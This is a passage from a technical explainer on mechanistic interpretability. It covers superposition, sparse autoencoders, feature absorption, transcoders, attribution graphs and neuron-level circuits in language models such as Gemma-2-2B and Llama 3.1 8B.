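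So far the network has only stored features and read them back. A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones, for example by combining "mentions a bank" and "mentions a river". Elhage and colleagues trained 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly.

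Each neuron responded to one feature when the features were always active, and to many when each feature was active 0.1% of the time. At frequencies in between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would nearly all contain its main feature.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons such computations need in general. Their main task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of n features, where each feature is 0 or 1 and only a small, fixed number are active at once. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) and so outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

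Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the neurons that connect to both. If A and B are both active, all of these neurons fire. If A and C are active but B is not, only the small share that also connect to C fire, so the average stays near zero.

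The construction needs about (log n)⁸/ε² neurons to keep the error below ε on every allowed input. If the inputs are in superposition, it needs about √n/ε² neurons, times some power of log n. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the error in the readings. With these layers, a deep network can emulate a logical circuit of width n on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, using about n^(2/3) neurons per layer and twice the circuit's depth.

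These results describe growth for very large n, so we can infer little from them about networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log n)⁸ alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to compute k ANDs. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of k ANDs, with only its weights changing from list to list. Even a fixed set of k pairs can be ordered in k! ways, and each order requires different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(k!) bits, or roughly k log k. A layer that connects m neurons to m neurons has m² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, m² must grow at least as fast as k log k.

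Therefore, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features, or about 100,000 features for 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants. A layer can store far more features than it can compute, because the number it can store grows exponentially with m. Adler and Shavit also show how to compute k features with about √k · log k neurons, which is close to their limit.

Hänni and colleagues' construction needs fewer neurons than this limit because it always computes the same complete set of pairs, so the weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute. Adler and Shavit prove a limit on what one architecture can be trained to do, and a particular function may need fewer neurons. They conclude that the number of weights is a good guide to how many features a network computes. If so, a full decomposition of a large model may need far more parts than the model has neurons.

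A classifier can detect features that the network never uses, including computed ones. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights is enough to read every AND of its inputs with small error.

Small trained networks do not always find these codes. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which Braun and others (2025) first trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and others (2026) then showed that the training target slightly mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

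Later in the series, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. With a squared-error loss, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but here it depended on the loss, and language models are trained with a different loss from these two.

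### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as in the code for redness and roundness, where the two features' directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and some method must still recover the features to a stated accuracy.

Scherlis and others (2022) explained polysemanticity as a way to divide limited capacity among features. They used the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues measured, D, which is a feature's share of a dimension. These shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, under the best division in a simplified toy model, important features each get a whole dimension, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between may share.

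Sharing dimensions helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so its kurtosis exceeds 3 when it is active less than a third of the time. This account refines superposition, since features still share dimensions because there are too few for each feature to have its own.

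Lecomte and others (2024) found a different cause, which Shi and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. They studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. At the random starting weights, two features may happen to align most closely with the same neuron, and noise or a penalty on activity during training can keep both on that neuron while others go unused. To estimate roughly how often this might happen, suppose 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. About five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would have no feature.

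The two causes need different remedies. If polysemanticity comes from limited capacity, removing it means adding neurons or losing features. If it comes from an accident of initialisation, a change in training might remove it without either. Widening the layer would reduce accidental sharing only slowly. In the same example, it would take nearly 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared pairs down to one. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

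### Evidence from trained networks

Elhage and colleagues offered mainly indirect evidence of superposition in real networks. Many networks have both polysemantic and easily interpretable neurons in the same layer, as the toy models do. In InceptionV1, an image network, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers. Superposition would explain this if later layers represent rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But incidental polysemanticity could also produce a mix of both kinds of neuron, and the explanation for InceptionV1 depends on the assumption that later features are rarer.

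Hänni and colleagues cite Gurnee and others (2023), who found that small groups of neurons in language models represent some two-word phrases that no single neuron represents. They also cite experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation hardly affected the output, as expected if later layers cleaned up interference. They call this weak evidence. A distributed code need not contain more features than dimensions, and a network could resist small changes for other reasons.

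Liu and others (2025) tested a prediction from a toy model with strong superposition, in which the loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. Shi and colleagues report that in open language models the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. However, Liu and others counted each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for each token. A model with more tokens than dimensions must give some tokens overlapping directions in that matrix, whatever happens in its hidden layers.

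Researchers have also tested whether interference explains adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Many small changes along overlapping directions can add up to a large false reading. In small networks that Stevinson and others (2026) trained on synthetic data, attacks closely followed the overlaps between classes. Once the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

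In image transformers, the attacks matched the overlaps more closely when the layer was narrower. Shi and colleagues note, though, that this measurement was a correlation and used the directions of the output classes, not features recovered from the hidden layers.

Attempts to count the features in hidden layers have given conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant image networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, and took this as a sign of less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's latents. Shi and colleagues reported that this estimate sometimes rose as networks became more resistant to attack. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, so neither counts them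 directly.

Kong and others (2026) changed capacity directly by splitting each neuron into several with fewer connections, while keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, most of all where each neuron had to represent many features. The same change made several image classifiers more accurate. These results fit the capacity account, though we can't tell from a classifier's improved accuracy how many features it stored before the change.

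The toy models show that training can produce superposition, but its extent in large language models is only inferred. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in these models a hypothesis. It adds that methods which learn a large dictionary of directions can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition, so their success would not show that a network has it.

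## Sparse feature directions learned from activations

If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, rotating its axes cannot separate them, because a rotation gives only as many directions as there are neurons. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common tool for finding structure in activations, has the same limit. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on, until it has one direction for each dimension. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a key reason researchers turned to methods that can find more directions than dimensions.

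In the pentagon code, five features lie in a plane, so PCA returns two directions. If the features are active one at a time and equally often, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, and PCA may return any pair of axes.

*Sparse dictionary learning* allows more directions than dimensions, but an activation then no longer has a unique description. In the pentagon, the direction of feature 2 lies between those of features 1 and 3, and

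w_2 = 1.618 (w_1 + w_3)

Feature 2 with value 1 therefore produces the same activation as features 1 and 3 with value 1.618 each. To choose between the two descriptions, the method assumes that few features are active at once, and picks feature 2 alone. But if features 1 and 3 are in fact both active with value 1, their sum is 0.618 w_2, and the method mistakenly picks feature 2 alone, with value 0.618. Olshausen and Field proposed sparse codes of this kind in 1997 as a model of the visual cortex, before the idea was applied to language models.

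### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. To train one, a researcher runs the original network on a large body of text and saves the activations at one place, for example the residual stream after a given layer. The SAE processes each activation a in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation with each row of W_enc, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinearity σ such as a ReLU. The result z has one entry for each *latent*, and most entries should be zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the entries of z, to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

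L = |a − â|² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active latents. Researchers usually fix the decoder's columns at length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

An SAE with five latents can recover the pentagon's features when one feature with value 1 is active at a time. Row i of its encoder is 1.447 w_i, with a bias of −0.447, and column i of its decoder is w_i. As in the toy model, the bias and the ReLU remove the false readings, so when feature 1 is active, only latent 1 is on, with value 1. The decoder then returns w_1 exactly. The penalty is λ, whereas describing the feature by its two neighbours would give a penalty of 3.236 λ.

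However, the bias that the ReLU needs makes weak values too low, as it did in the toy model. The penalty also lowers every value. With a single feature of value 1, for example, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2.

Later designs avoid one or both problems. A JumpReLU sets readings below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold just above 0.309 and no bias, it would return both 1 and 0.5 correctly in the pentagon. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some activations get more latents than others.

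Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and each SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension. Between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time. Researchers call this count L0. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one processor.

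### The first results on language models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Cunningham and others (2023) and Bricken and others (2023) then applied them to small transformers and found latents that responded to recognisable things, such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Templeton and others (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and others (2024) did so on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which made the method available to researchers who could not afford to train their own.

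These results showed that SAEs find many latents that people can describe. They depended heavily on the examples that activated each latent most, the kind of evidence that had misled researchers about neurons in BERT. Such examples give information about *precision*, the share of a latent's activations that fit its description, but not about *recall*, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the latent. Several groups, including Templeton's, noticed that recall was often poor.

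### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Bricken and others also found that the latents an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. A small SAE might have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a simple case from Gemma Scope, in which one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless because a researcher can easily find both latents and use them together. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether splitting is a problem at all.

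*Feature absorption* is harder to detect. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake", with orthogonal unit directions s and k. Both features are active on the word "snake", so the activation is s + k. An SAE with one latent per feature represents this activation with two active latents, each with value 1, giving a penalty of 2λ.

Now suppose training changes the direction of the "snake" latent to (s + k)/√2. This latent alone, with a value of √2, can rebuild s + k just as well, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ and the number of active latents falls from two to one. But the "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "snake", or the SAE would add s twice. Its encoder can do this by computing s · a − k · a, which is 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "snake". The penalty is therefore lower when the "starts with S" latent has a gap at "snake".

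Absorption happens because the features form a hierarchy, in which "starts with S" is active whenever "snake" is. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such cases, and reproduced it in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on the sum of both directions. The two features outside the hierarchy were unaffected.

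The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not respond to "short". Latent 1085 responded to variants of that word instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear classifier's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on the S tokens it detected, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

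To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated one latent at a time. Ablating latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. This latent was therefore carrying the spelling information missing from the general latent.

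They then measured how common absorption was across hundreds of SAEs. They counted a token as a case of absorption if the linear classifier recognised its first letter, all the SAE's main latents for that letter were off, and a single other latent aligned with the classifier had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in those with more latents or fewer active ones. The method fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another token. The count is also conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakly active. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, adds measures for these partial cases.

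First letters are a convenient test case because anyone can check them, but researchers trying to detect deception have no list of correct answers. A latent for deception might look reliable on the examples that activate it most strongly, yet fail to activate on kinds of deception that have their own latents.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the missing part may matter to the model. To test this, researchers insert the reconstructed activations into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and others (2024) did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The increase in loss is smaller than this comparison makes it sound, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Still, the reconstruction was missing much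 of what the model had learned from the extra training.

Engels and others (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict much of the direction and size of an SAE's reconstruction error, so the error isn't just noise. An SAE may therefore consistently omit structured information, such as features that do not correspond to single directions. Some researchers add the error back as an extra term so that the model behaves normally, but this term contains everything the SAE failed to explain.

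Larger dictionaries reduce the error but have drawbacks. An SAE like those that Korznikov and colleagues trained has about 340 million weights, so one for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would need nearly nine billion, several times as many as the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues add that a dictionary could in the limit give every data point its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. According to Chanin's measurements, wider dictionaries would have more absorption long before they reached that limit.

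### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computes them. If one SAE finds a latent before an MLP layer and another finds a latent after it, the earlier latent's effect on the later one passes through thousands of neurons and depends on which of them the rest of the input has activated. A researcher can measure this effect on one input, but it may differ on another.

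A *transcoder* replaces the layer instead of describing its output. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but takes the MLP layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

L = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ_i z_i

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how this simplifies the search for circuits. If latent i in one layer has decoder direction d_i, and latent j in a later layer has encoder direction e_j, then the direct contribution of i to j is

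z_i (d_i · e_j)

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input, and only z_i changes. If the dot product is 0.5 and latent i has value 3, latent i adds 1.5 to latent j's value before the nonlinearity. A similar formula covers contributions that pass through an attention head.

One can also take the dot product of an encoder direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk". Dunefsky and colleagues could infer from the weights alone that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

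"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared transcoders with SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well for a given number of active latents. In a blind test, 41 of 50 transcoder latents were judged interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents, a difference well within chance. The learning rate was chosen for the transcoders and used for both, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage. The paper's case for transcoders therefore depends mainly on the simpler circuits. A transcoder is still a substitute trained to imitate a layer, unlike methods that split the layer's own weights.

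### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all the layers of a model at once. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ z_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. If several layers strengthen the same feature in turn, one latent can represent it across all of those layers, which makes the circuit shorter.

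Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder. This *replacement model* predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded those where the original was wrong and easy ones where it gave its prediction a probability above 80%.

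To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model by adding each layer's reconstruction error back in and fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly. With these values fixed, each latent's value before its nonlinearity is a sum of contributions from earlier parts. An *attribution graph* shows these sums. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible output tokens, and each edge is weighted by one direct contribution.

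A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers merge latents with similar roles by hand.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed several parallel paths. One path worked out the last digit, using a latent that responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and supported an answer ending in 5. Others estimated the sum at roughly 92, and together the paths gave 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9, and the size estimate hardly changed. But reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, where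 the same logic would predict 92.

Interventions like these are the main evidence for the graphs, since a replacement model may produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects mostly agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. But they kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions too, so these tests cannot detect mistakes that come from leaving attention out. The graphs show what information a head moved between tokens, but not why it attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

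Connections across layers can also hide steps in the model's computation. Suppose that a model computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in a later layer. A latent that detects A can contribute directly to the output of both layers, so the transcoder may reproduce C without a latent for B. The sparsity penalty favours this because it uses one fewer active latent. The graph would then omit B and show A leading directly to C.

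Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test of circuit tracing on a behaviour that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. Hanna and others (2023) had traced this to MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt. Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents and 59% token accuracy, and built a graph for this one prompt.

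Goodfire's researchers found relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the result was less tidy. One of the most influential latents promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could support 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and also responded just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". The researchers note that choosing latents from several prompts might have given a clearer result.

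The method has spread quickly despite these problems. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Comparisons with partly random dictionaries

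If a real model's features are unknown, researchers can judge a dictionary only by indirect measures, such as how well it reconstructs activations and how easily its features can be described. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found the right directions.

They began with synthetic data, drawing 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and making each activation a sum of about 20 of them. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if a latent's direction closely matched it. All four types' reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations (the *explained variance*). TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which has a hierarchical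 dictionary) recovered only 7–9%.

The recovered features were almost all common ones, which helps explain how both figures can be true. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. But rarity alone does not explain the failures, because the same three types of SAE also failed in a second test where every feature was equally common. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features in that test. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

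Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with one part frozen at random values. In one version they froze the decoder, so the directions were random. In another they froze the encoder, so each latent responded to a random projection of the activation, and training could adjust only its threshold and decoder direction. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

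They tested all of these on four measures, including interpretability, probing and editing. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. For probing, they tried to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single latent. For editing, they replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language its people speak.

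The best partly random dictionaries came close to the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single version achieved all three. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
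| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary, which did best on interpretability and editing, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.02 along a given feature, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a component of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. With the decoder completely frozen, it fell to about 0.56. Small changes to the directions therefore seem to matter a lot for editing.

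The frozen decoder's good probing score is not surprising either, because the probe uses the latents' values, which come from a trained encoder. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and it gave the lowest probing score, 0.638, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

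An edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5 on the editing measure, which averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about either dictionary.

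Across the two models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Training therefore improves SAEs, though often by less than the absolute scores suggest. Heap and others (2025) raised a related worry when they found interpretable latents in transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and recommend that researchers report every new design's margin over partly random versions.

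They also probed with five latents instead of one, and the fully trained SAEs beat the best frozen versions by only 3% to 8%. They use this result to counter the possible defence that latents are meaningful in groups even if single latents are not. In any case, most uses of SAEs depend on single latents, which researchers label and alter one at a time.

### Comparisons with supervised methods

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can collect labelled examples and train a linear classifier on the activations. This takes far less compute than training an SAE and often works better. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE latents matched the classifier's accuracy. Kantamneni and others (2025) compared the two approaches on a wide range of classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for SAE latents. On AxBench (Wu and others, 2025), a benchmark for steering a model's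 output, even simple methods did better than SAEs. Smith and others (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similarly disappointing results and gave SAE research a lower priority.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons test the wrong skill, because an SAE can turn up concepts that nobody thought to label and a classifier cannot. Few people would have trained a classifier for "6 + 9" before seeing it in the attribution graph for addition. Even in a labelled task, Kantamneni and others found one latent that classified sentences by grammaticality more accurately than the dataset's official labels. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their latents are imperfect and expect better methods to replace them, but consider them interpretable enough to build circuits from. This defence would be stronger with a measure of how often such discoveries are right, which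 the classification and steering benchmarks do not provide.

Sharkey and colleagues list several reasons why an SAE might lack a latent for a useful concept. The dictionary may be too small, or the model may not represent the concept in the way people do. The training text also matters. Kissane and others (2024) found that SAEs trained on ordinary text had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations did. Choosing better data can fix this, but SAEs were supposed to find a network's basic units, which should not depend on the text used to look for them. More data may not solve the problem, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that dictionaries can function well without containing reproducible features.

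## Where neurons still work as units

Unlike SAE latents, a model's neurons don't depend on an SAE's dictionary size, sparsity setting or training text. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, because together they carry out the layer's computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons need about as many parts as circuits made of SAE latents, provided the neurons are measured in the right place and ranked with a good method. Researchers had expected neuron circuits to need far more parts, because many neurons are polysemantic.

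### Activations and outputs of an MLP layer

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model from Meta. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". A harder template puts a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Two more templates contain relative clauses. For each of the four templates, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested it on 40 held-out pairs.

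They estimated how much each candidate part affected the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the k highest-scoring parts and set the others to their averages. This gives the faithfulness score F described earlier. They then ablated the circuit instead and scored what remained:

C = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

A perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0. The comparison SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection with eight latents for each dimension of the activations. Arora and colleagues also allowed circuits to include the SAEs' reconstruction errors.

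The result depends on what counts as a neuron. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input x, after passing one of them through a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU:

h_i = SiLU(g_i) u_i, where g_i = w_gate,i · x and u_i = w_up,i · x

y = W_down h

The 14,336 values in h are the layer's *MLP activations*. The down-projection matrix W_down converts them into the *MLP output* y, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the coordinates of y as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the values in h instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

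They attribute the difference to the privileged basis. A nonlinearity acts separately on each coordinate of h, as in the image networks where rotating the filters destroyed their match with concepts. Nothing acts separately on the coordinates of y. Each neuron adds a multiple of one column of W_down to the output, and that column can have nonzero entries in every coordinate. Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and its column is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A circuit built from activations needs only that neuron, while a circuit built from outputs needs all four coordinates. The earlier comparisons therefore tested axes that are not privileged, so their poor results are weak evidence about neurons.

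### Ranking neurons with RelP

Changing the site left neurons somewhat behind SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing how they estimated each part's effect. They had started with *integrated gradients*, which moves a part's value v step by step from its value on the other sentence in the pair, v(x′), to its value on the original, v(x). It multiplies the whole change by the average gradient along the way:

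score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂v

The average requires several passes through the network, ten in these experiments, and can be noisy in deep models. *RelP*, short for relevance patching, needs only one. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, whose attention weights, normalisation factors and SiLU gates stay fixed at their values for the sentence in question:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m_simplified/∂v

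Jafari and others (2025) developed the method at the same time as Arora and colleagues, who were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

Fixing the gates makes most of the model linear, but each neuron still multiplies two sums. If the sums are 2 and 3 and the fixed gate factor is 1, the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, or 12 in total, which counts the neuron's contribution twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two values are multiplied, which brings the total back to 6. The simplified model is used only to rank the neurons, and all tests of the resulting circuits use the original model.

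In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with RelP, with each neuron counted separately at every token. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and remained competitive with SAEs.

The circuits are less sparse in connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. RelP's advantage may also be limited to small components, since its average score only matched that of an older gradient method on a benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as components.

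### Steering the steps of an inference

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and others (2025) had used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how one of Anthropic's Claude models answers this question, and found latents for an intermediate step, "Texas", between "Dallas" and "Austin".

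For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. A language model had already written a short description of each one from texts that activate it. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and others had found.

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

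This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in reaching Austin, and that a few neurons carry out that step. We learn less about the other 234 neurons in the circuit. The researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense, and chose the multiplier for each group separately, so the diagram shows the circuit in its most understandable form. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

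### One role in a task, several meanings elsewhere

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each has one meaning across all inputs. A neuron might respond to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, for example. None of the subject-verb agreement sentences contains a formula, so on this task the neuron would behave exactly like a plural detector.

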